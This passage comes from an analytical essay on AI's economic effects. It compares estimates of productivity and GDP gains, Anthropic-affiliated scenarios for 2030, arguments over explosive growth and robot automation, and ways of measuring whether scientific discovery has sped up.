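| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The share of exposed tasks makes the biggest difference, and it is also one of Aghion and Bunel's least certain inputs. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from a study that rated how much time language models could save on particular tasks, while Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent comes from one that looked at the abilities people need for their work. A job that requires a lot of reading might count as exposed by the second method even if AI could do few of its tasks. The second study also gives a share of tasks, and Aghion and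 Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar.

Studies that use similar evidence can define exposure differently. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. If AI could automate 45 per cent of the work in every job, no job would count as exposed under this rule, while a count of tasks would put exposure at 45 per cent.

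Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on the second input. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a computer vision study of how often AI would be worth using at the prices of the time. By keeping that figure for ten years, he in effect assumes that AI will get no cheaper. In the same study, the share rises to about 50 per cent within ten years if costs fall by 22 per cent a year, and to about 80 per cent if they halve every year.

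Estimates of the savings differ mostly because they include different experiments. Acemoglu averages a 14 per cent gain among customer service staff and a 40 per cent gain in professional writing. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 per cent gain among programmers, which Acemoglu leaves out because the experiment tested a very narrow task. They also use the higher figure that the customer service staff reached after a few months.

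Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year from other combinations of published inputs. Most other estimates fall within it. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.25 to 0.6 points, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, get up to 0.9 points from a study of 65 American industries. For countries such as the United States, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gives 0.4 to 1.3 points, depending on how fast firms adopt AI. That range is for labour productivity, which usually rises by more than TFP.

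None of these estimates reaches even the lowest growth threshold that economists have proposed for transformative AI, a tripling of TFP growth. If TFP normally grows by 1 per cent a year, tripling that rate would take 2 extra percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel also expect the gain in growth to end once all firms have adopted AI.

### The AI behind the 2024 inputs

The inputs to the 2024 estimates describe the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu's measure of exposure covers tasks that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, could do in principle. In the customer service experiment, AI only suggested replies to staff, who still dealt with the customers.

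People now delegate much more to AI. Korinek and colleagues report that users hand over the task to the model in about half of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The share is about three quarters when companies connect their own software to the model. A measure of how much GPT-4 could speed up a person's work is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks AI can now perform.

The time AI saves on each task is less clear. Acemoglu's experiments found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, whereas Anthropic's figures from January 2026 imply that they worked 9 to 12 times as fast. Both cover just under a fifth of wages. *AI Economics* reports that Anthropic's figures imply an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere.

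Those speeds come from conversations that people chose to have with Claude, so they probably overrepresent tasks that suit it. Anthropic's own economists use much lower figures. An earlier study of Claude conversations implied that workers got about five times as much done on a task. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that in mid-2026 workers get 1.35 to 1.57 times as much done, because field trials and data from leading firms show gains of about that size. That equals a cost saving of 26 to 36 per cent, so Acemoglu's 27 per cent is still within the range. His estimates of how many tasks AI can do, and how many are worth giving to it, are much more out of date.

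### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude. It covers the American economy up to the start of 2030. They call their three cases scenarios rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can do 14 per cent of the work that people did before it arrived, with each task weighted by its wages, and people use it for 10 per cent of the work it can do. AI therefore does 1.4 per cent of the total (0.14 × 0.10). The 14 per cent estimate comes from how people use Claude at work. The 10 per cent estimate is a judgement based on a government survey in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025. It is lower than the survey figure because a firm that uses AI does so for only some of its work.

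| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work it actually does | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
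| **Results** | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain on each task. A worker with AI gets 57 per cent more done, so each task costs 36 per cent less. The paper's exact solution is 2.9 per cent instead of 3.2, and a small contribution from faster research brings the total to 3.1 per cent.

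GDP rises by 8.3 per cent because AI also makes it profitable to invest in more capital, such as data centres. The capital stock ends up 13.8 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns a little over 40 per cent of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5 per cent to output, while higher unemployment reduces it by about half a per cent.

Comparing this 8.3 per cent with Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent would be misleading, because Acemoglu's figure is for TFP. The MIT Stone Center converts the three scenarios into average annual TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points from 2024 to 2030. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of TFP gains is higher than the substantial scenario's.

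The results also depend on how readily investors supply more capital. The estimates above assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the rent it earns. If it grew by only 1 per cent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 per cent higher than without AI, and average wages would be 9 per cent lower. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 per cent higher and average wages 30 per cent higher.

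### Why growth would slow again

The model's elasticity of 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, makes work that still needs people a bottleneck. Leaving out research, the authors' equation for TFP, compared with 1 without AI, simplifies to:

TFP = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × share of work done with AI × (1 − √relative cost))²

In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 per cent of the work and cuts its cost by 55 per cent, so TFP rises by 13 per cent. If that work became free, TFP would rise by 49 per cent. For TFP to rise further, AI would have to do more kinds of work, and the model limits it to cognitive occupations, which make up 62 per cent of employment. If AI did all the work in those occupations at no cost, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high as without AI.

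Growth in the extreme scenario is fast but temporary. The paper's projections stop at 2030, but in its model AI would eventually run out of cognitive work to take over, and growth would slow while output stayed high. Research does little to remove this limit in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than without AI, an estimate the paper describes as probably a lower bound.

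The extreme scenario would still pass some of the proposed thresholds. Its growth rate of 15.4 per cent is logarithmic, equal to ordinary growth of 16.6 per cent, or about 16 per cent per person. At that rate, MacAskill's side would win the August 2026 bet. TFP would grow by 7.3 per cent in that year, more than seven times its normal rate, but GDP growth would be far below the 30 per cent that defines explosive growth. The authors call the growth rate unprecedented, although American output grew faster during mobilisation for the Second World War.

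Workers as a group would gain almost nothing from this growth. They would receive 45 per cent of an economy 32 per cent larger, which equals about 60 per cent of output without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), the same amount they would receive without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations would be 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs would be 34 per cent higher.

### How extreme is the extreme scenario?

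Anthropic's website describes this scenario in stronger terms than the technical report does. In the report, AI can do about 80 per cent of cognitive work in 2030 but does just under half of it. People do the rest, and cognitive employment is 21.5 per cent lower than in mid-2026. In the website's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI outperforms people at "the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks" and does nearly all of them by itself, so a reader could easily conclude that almost nobody does office work any more.

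According to the website, this scenario would probably need AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues assume a large gain on each task, which can include any gains from self-improvement, but the model doesn't calculate whether or when AI would start improving itself.

### What the scenarios leave out

Robots are the most important omission for long-term growth. The authors assume that AI has no direct effect on physical work, which is the main reason their estimates don't go beyond 2030. Cheap, capable robots would increase how much the economy could produce and could take the jobs that displaced office workers move into.

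The model also leaves out catastrophes, financial crises and government responses. A law against replacing doctors with AI would slow adoption, while subsidies for retraining might help displaced workers find jobs sooner.

The model also leaves out the effect of job losses on demand. If thousands of office workers lose their jobs, they may spend less in shops and restaurants, which then lay off their own staff. The model assumes that customers buy everything the economy can produce, so it may understate unemployment in the extreme scenario. On the other hand, it also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres.

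Anthropic has a financial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's. It also provides its equations and an online tool that lets anyone change the main assumptions, so critics can check the arithmetic. The company's interest matters more for the choice of scenarios and for the estimate of today's AI use, which depends partly on the company's data.

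Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse it. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

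### What the American public expects

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues in August 2026. Respondents judged when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how much it would do alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The researchers put each person's answers into the model to calculate GDP, so respondents did not have to forecast it themselves.

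The median result for 2030 is GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's website gives 10 per cent.) The middle half of results runs from 3 to 19 per cent. These figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. Many of the others received questions about 2027 instead, and some answered "not sure".

The result depends heavily on how the paper converts eight tasks into a share of the economy. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030, which the paper counts as 71 per cent of cognitive work. But the median respondent in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 27 per cent of their own working hours. With that figure, AI could do about 17 per cent of all work in 2030, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how easily AI could replace them, or the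 eight tasks may be a poor sample of what office workers do.

### Can the model give a date?

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030 because Korinek and colleagues chose inputs for 2030 that produce it. If AI spread the same way but five years later, the same equations would give roughly the same growth in 2035. The date is an assumption that economists have to justify with evidence from outside the model.

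AI use would have to grow from 1.4 per cent of work in mid-2026 to reach the levels the scenarios assume for the start of 2030: about threefold in the modest scenario, almost ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. Economists can't yet tell from GDP which of these paths, if any, the United States is on, because almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027.

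## What would have to be true for the economy to grow by more than 10 per cent a year?

Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario is temporary because AI takes over only office work and eventually runs out of it. Growth could stay above 10 per cent for much longer if machines could also do physical work, including the work of building more machines.

### Machines that build machines

If a workshop has ten carpenters and ten saws, an eleventh saw adds almost nothing, because nobody is free to use it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it applies to whole countries too. When capital earns a third of income, doubling the number of machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. Robot carpenters would remove this limit, because the owner could buy them along with the saws, and doubling both would double the amount of furniture made.

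Labour is probably the only important input that can't readily expand in step with the economy, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what follows if machines can do everything that workers do. Output then depends almost entirely on the amount of capital, and:

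growth = (saving rate × yearly output per unit of capital) − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that people invest, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a robot and the equipment around it cost $100,000 and produce $50,000 of output a year, or 0.5 units of output per unit of capital. If the owners invest 30 per cent of that output, they have $15,000 a year to spend on machines. They spend $5,000 replacing what wears out, and the other $10,000 buys a tenth of another robot. So the economy grows by (0.3 × 0.5) − 0.05, or 10 per cent a year.

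The next table shows growth for other values, with depreciation still at 5 per cent.

| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital: 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| 30% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| 40% | 11% | 15% | 35% |

The American economy is now close to the 3 per cent case. Jones and Tonetti use an investment rate of 20 per cent, depreciation of 5 per cent and capital worth two and a half years of output, or 0.4 units of annual output per unit of capital. At those values, full automation would hardly change the growth rate. Output per unit of capital might be below 0.4 at first, because today's machines work alongside people, who don't count as capital, and a robot economy would need more machines to do those people's jobs.

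Growth above 10 per cent therefore needs full automation and either machines that produce much more for their cost or people who invest a much larger share of output. Higher investment is plausible, since useful robots would earn high returns. Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages. If better technology keeps raising output per unit of capital, growth speeds up each year.

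Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe GATE, a larger model meant to bridge the gap between economists and AI developers. In GATE, AI causes growth surges more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected, and large investments in AI are worthwhile. They call for only moderate optimism. Epoch AI estimates about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by the end of this century.

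Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts require output to exactly double when the number of machines doubles. If output slightly less than doubles, perhaps because land is scarce, growth from adding machines eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of infinite output, but growth of 10 per cent a year doesn't need such an exact balance. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by land's share of income, so with TFP growth of 1 per cent and a land share of 5 per cent, output grows by 20 per cent a year.

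The economy could take a very long time to reach that long-run rate, however. If the model starts from the American figures above, growth begins at just under 4 per cent and takes about 85 years to reach 10. For the next few decades, the cost of robots matters much more than the scarcity of land. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

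### What if some tasks still need people?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything. As automated products become cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines can't make. Because of this shift, which economists call a Baumol effect, slow progress in a few tasks can hold back the whole economy.

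Suppose half of all tasks are office tasks and half are physical, with half the workforce in each. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

total output = 2 ÷ (1/office output + 1/physical output)

Office output and physical output both start at 1, so total output is 1. If AI makes office output unlimited, 1/office output falls to zero and total output rises to 2. It can't rise further while physical output stays at 1. But the office workers are no longer needed for office tasks. If they all move to physical tasks and do them as well as the people already there, physical output doubles and total output rises to 4.

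Doubling output over ten years takes growth of 7 per cent a year, and quadrupling it takes 15 per cent. Over twenty years, the same increases take only 3.5 and 7 per cent a year. Double-digit growth from office AI alone would therefore depend on quickly retraining tens of millions of people and giving them enough tools, vans and building sites to work with. Once they had all changed jobs, this source of growth would end.

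The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output if workers stay (growth over ten years) | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times (3% a year) | 2.7 times (10% a year) |
| 0.5 | 2 times (7%) | 4 times (15%) |
| 0.75 | 8 times (23%) | 16 times (32%) |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also point out that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, although computing power grew enormously, as we would expect if the elasticity were below one. But most of that computing power needed a person to use it. People might find many more uses for AI that can do a whole job unaided, so past spending on computers may be a poor guide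 to future spending on AI.

The calculation also assumes that machines will never be able to do physical tasks. If they keep taking over some of the remaining tasks, growth continues. With an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the tasks that need people quadruples output, provided there is enough capital, because the whole workforce can concentrate on the tasks that are left. Automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year therefore produces growth of about 2 per cent a year. Growth of 10 per cent requires automating 4.7 per cent of them each year, or 6.5 per cent with Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity.

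Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has recently automated about 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks each year. The figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT to judge how far machines had taken over each task in different years. If it is about right, automation would have to go roughly three or four times as fast for the economy to grow by more than 10 per cent a year.

Their simulations, in which automation also speeds up research, show that growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. When automation follows the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, a sign that the model has broken down. The fast simulation already has growth of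 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the true rate, so its dates are probably too early. But it shows that bottlenecks can delay very fast growth without preventing it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly argues that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset the drag from tasks that are not automated.

### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept that a capabilities explosion is already happening and that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they consider 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest thinking first about how rich people will be, and only then about growth rates. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year, for example, would make people 100 times as rich in 30 years. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, income must then grow by almost 25 per cent a year to rise tenfold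 within 15 years.

In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

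A list like this can make fast growth look less likely than it is. If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 per cent. But they aren't independent, since AI that could automate research would also help to design robots. Growth of 10 per cent may also not need all five.

### Robots and the pace of automation

Automating the whole economy requires robots. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) expects AI to do little for care, construction and hospitality. According to the article, manufacturing, law and banking together make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would add about 20 per cent to total output. Spread over ten years, that is only about 1.8 per cent a year.

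Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report for Open Philanthropy considered growth of 30 per cent a year, is more optimistic about physical work. Benjamin Jones reviewed the report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, and Davidson replied. Davidson argues that before robots are good enough, AI could give human workers expert advice as they work, so that somebody with little training could repair a boiler. Later, it could direct the movements of versatile robots.

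Guidance could help a great deal, but a person would still be needed at the boiler. Robots could do that person's work, but firms would need an enormous number of them. If factories had already made 100,000 robots as capable as people and doubled the number every year, it would take almost 11 years to match America's roughly 160 million workers, or about nine if each robot worked three shifts. An early start on robots therefore matters a great deal for growth in the 2030s. At first, robots would be most valuable in the factories that make robots, because they would speed up the production of more.

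Jones also expects political resistance to new technology from people who own old equipment or whose skills are about to lose their value. Most of the world's population lives in countries that haven't managed to use the technology that already exists. Davidson answers that places with looser rules would prosper and others would copy them. Where the law requires a qualified person, AI might do most of the work and leave the person to approve it. That seems likely in accounting, but the argument is less convincing for building a power station, where local opposition can stop the work even if the design is good.

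### Spending on what machines make

Farming is the standard example of how productivity gains in a sector can add less to growth as its share of spending falls. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But Jones notes that agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent, so further progress in it now adds little to total output.

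Some services may also keep human workers because customers prefer dealing with people. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services. Even full automation might not provide more of everything people want. Self-driving cars would free people from driving, but as Jones says, putting more of them on the road wouldn't get anybody home faster and could make traffic worse.

Davidson replies that people would have plenty to buy before such limits mattered. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, while some people spend over $1 million a year. If AI let everybody live like them, output would rise a hundredfold, which over 18 years would mean growth of about 30 per cent a year. He adds that this would require few new kinds of infrastructure.

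The example shows that people aren't close to running out of things to want, but it is weaker evidence that machines could supply them. Rich people spend heavily on houses in desirable places and on other people's time, and neither would become a hundred times more plentiful if machines did. Many of their other purchases, such as larger homes and better medical care, could become much more common. Growth of 10 per cent for 15 years would raise output only fourfold, leaving most of the world still far poorer than the people in Davidson's example. The scarcity of good locations and human company therefore seems a better argument against 30 per cent growth lasting for decades than against 10 per cent for 15 years.

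Entirely new products complicate the measurement of growth. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* describes an imaginary economy in which one advance automates all existing production and also makes a new product possible. Measured growth might not rise, even though people could have far more of everything they had before.

### Buyers, cyberattacks and research

Most studies of AI estimate how much it will raise productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). People who lose their jobs to machines may also be unable to buy what the machines make. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* reports that the economics papers behind common growth forecasts don't discuss this possibility.

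The income would instead go to the owners of the machines, who could spend it or invest it in more machines. Both count as demand. Demand would fall short if the owners did neither, perhaps because they expected few customers, but a government could counter this by taxing them and giving the money to people who would spend it. A collapse in demand could therefore interrupt fast growth, especially if jobs disappeared suddenly, but it would be unlikely to last for decades unless governments did nothing.

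The effect of cyberattacks on growth depends largely on what they destroy. If they destroyed 5 per cent of output every year, output would be 5 per cent lower, but after the first year it could still grow at the same rate, since the damage would grow no faster than the economy. Attacks that destroyed 5 per cent of all machines every year would double depreciation from 5 to 10 per cent, which would cut growth in the robot example from 10 to 5 per cent. Fear of attacks could also slow growth by persuading firms to keep people in charge of important systems.

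Explosive progress in technology appears to be the least necessary assumption on Moll and Imas's list. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone could greatly speed up growth, while automating research alone might not. By the formula for growth, a country that invests 20 per cent of its output needs 0.75 units of output per unit of capital to grow by 10 per cent, compared with 0.4 today. Technology would have to improve enough to nearly double that ratio, which would be difficult within 15 years but would fall far short of explosive progress. Automated research could still matter greatly by bringing cheap, capable robots sooner.

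### Which history is the guide?

Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for well over a century. Over a longer period, growth in total world output has sped up. *Eureka all day long* (2025) puts the average at 0.1 per cent a year in the 17 centuries before 1700, 0.5 per cent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 per cent by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8 per cent in the twentieth. These rates include population growth, and some of the later growth came from poorer countries catching up.

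People who expect fast growth see the long acceleration as the better guide. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that a speed-up of roughly this size is "something of a historical norm", because farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies much faster than farmers. Robin Hanson similarly describes history as a series of jumps between growth rates. David Roodman instead fitted a smooth curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years. The curve heads towards infinity around the middle of this century, so no real economy could follow it for long.

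In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause for the acceleration. A larger population has more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra people. Machines that could do human work would restore it, since extra output could be used to build more machines that work and invent. Davidson's case for explosive growth relies on this mechanism as well as on the historical trend.

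Jones notes in his review that figures for the distant past are poor, but he is confident that growth did speed up. American income per person is now about 100 times the minimum that people need to survive. If it had always grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have been at that minimum around 1790 and too low for anyone to survive before then. Earlier growth must therefore have been much slower, but this calculation doesn't show whether it rose smoothly or in a single jump.

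Davidson argues that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, so another tenfold rise, to 30 per cent, has some precedent. Jones objects that this ratio depends on the earlier rate. If that rate was 0.03 per cent, growth rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 per cent plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thinks the only reliable lesson is that growth once rose by about 3 percentage points. A similar rise from today's 2 per cent would bring it to 5 per cent, about the top of Moll and Imas's baseline.

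Davidson accepts that the ratio depends heavily on the ancient rate, and says he now relies on the argument less. He would count only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, which excludes rates close to zero. He also imagines two economists in 1600, after growth has risen from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent. One says that growth could rise tenfold again. The other replies that growth has risen by only about 0.3 points in all of history, and that 3 per cent would be absurdly fast. The first economist would have been right. The example is a good reason not to rule out 30 per cent just because it sounds strange, but it doesn't make 30 per cent likely, since somebody in 1900 who predicted another tenfold rise within a century would have been wrong.

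The steady 2 per cent growth is strong evidence about technologies that leave people with essential work, such as electricity and computers. Jones stresses that growth didn't accelerate even as the amount of computing that a dollar could buy rose by more than 30 per cent a year. The steady growth is much weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all work, because no economy has had them. The longer record doesn't show what such machines would do either. It shows that growth rates can change greatly, but the changes took generations.

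Besiroglu's other precedent is catch-up growth, which has often exceeded 10 per cent a year. Countries such as China were copying technology from abroad, which is easier than inventing it, but growth through automation would also consist largely of copying, with factories making more and more copies of machines that engineers already knew how to build. China's growth suggests that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough to grow at double-digit rates. Growth through automation would have to wait, however, until somebody had built robots cheap and capable enough to copy, whereas China could copy machines that already worked elsewhere.

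## How could one tell that scientific discovery has sped up?

Some forecasters expect AI to bring many inventions within a few years, including cheap, capable robots, and they state the threshold in years of ordinary progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved over the next 50-100 years" into 5 to 10 years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that people walk on the Moon less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific.

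Both predictions imply a roughly tenfold speedup, although Amodei's ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years of progress in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

### What is a century of progress?

Amodei compares AI's results with what human biologists would have achieved without it, which nobody can observe. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate their threshold with the past century, which is on record. The choice of baseline matters a great deal if progress is measured by the number of results. Scientists publish about 4 per cent more papers each year. At today's annual output, they would need about 25 years to publish as many papers as in the last century, so doing it in a decade would take 2.5 times today's output. If growth continued at 4 per cent, the next century's papers would equal about 1,250 years of today's output, and publishing them in a decade would take 125 times today's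 output.

If progress means percentage growth, two centuries with the same growth rate contain equal progress. Total factor productivity (TFP) that grows by 1 per cent a year rises 2.7-fold in any century. To rise 2.7-fold in a decade, it would have to grow by 10.5 per cent a year.

Amodei also names checkable outcomes, such as a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, which registries already count. But a forecast for medicine as a whole would need many such outcomes, chosen in advance, because forecasters could otherwise pick whichever disease had improved most.

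### Papers, patents and citations

Papers and patents are easy to count, but their numbers can rise without more discoveries. A chemist can publish one experiment as three short papers, and a company can file ten narrow patents around one invention. AI makes both easier to write, so a rise in either count is weaker evidence of discovery than it used to be.

Citations offer a way to look for importance instead of volume. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by whether later work cited them in place of what came before. For each paper:

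disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

The CD index measures how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. The score is (A − B) / (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. If A is 60 and B and C are 20 each, the score is 0.4. The maximum is 1, when all of these later papers cite the paper and none cite its references. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

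Much of that fall may come from poor records. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1, because B and C are zero. Databases often lack the references of older papers, which makes older work look more disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they adjust for this. Longer reference lists also lower the score. If C in the example rises from 20 to 200 because authors cite more, the score drops from 0.4 to 0.14, although the paper is just as original. AI that adds references to every manuscript could therefore make science look less disruptive while discovery was speeding up.

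### Expert judgement and practical outcomes

Experts can judge importance directly. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked 93 physicists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. The physicists tended to rate discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s above later ones. The fame of some discoveries may have influenced their ratings, since every physicist learns quantum mechanics as a student. The method is also slow. Collison and Nielsen stopped at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committees had rewarded very little later work.

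Practical outcomes are harder to dispute, but many take years to appear. The American drug regulator approves about 50 new drugs a year, and scientists discovered most of them more than a decade before approval. If AI multiplied drug discoveries tenfold tomorrow, approvals might hardly change until the late 2030s. Crop yields respond sooner but have physical limits. American farmers harvested under 30 bushels of corn an acre a century ago and harvest about 180 now. Repeating that sixfold rise in a decade would take growth of 20 per cent a year, and plants may be unable to capture enough sunlight for it. Yields could therefore grow more slowly than that even if science had sped up.

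Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, but it is measured with error, reflects management and regulation as well as science, and responds only after firms have put a discovery to use.

### Progress per researcher

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), combined outcomes like these with a measure of effort:

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome ÷ number of researchers

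"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so the estimate also reflects spending on equipment. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

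| Outcome | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −7% |
| American TFP | 1930–2015 | −5% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6 to −10% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3 to +1% |

The two figures for corn and cotton use a narrower and a broader definition of relevant research. Over the whole period, American research effort rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

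Part of the decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. If a fixed team of breeders adds 2 bushels an acre every year, growth is 2 per cent when the yield is 100 and 1 per cent when it is 200. Their research productivity halves by this measure, even though they add as many bushels as before. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that TFP has also grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. But if the yearly gain stayed constant while research effort rose 23-fold, research productivity still fell steeply.

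Research productivity is also the wrong test for Amodei's prediction, because it divides the growth rate of the outcome by research effort. The growth rate itself shows whether discovery is faster. If a laboratory spends ten times as much on AI and its field then advances twice as fast, discovery has sped up, although research productivity has fallen by 80 per cent.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

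On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI did not release its prompts, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat claims that one AI agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can reproduce the results.

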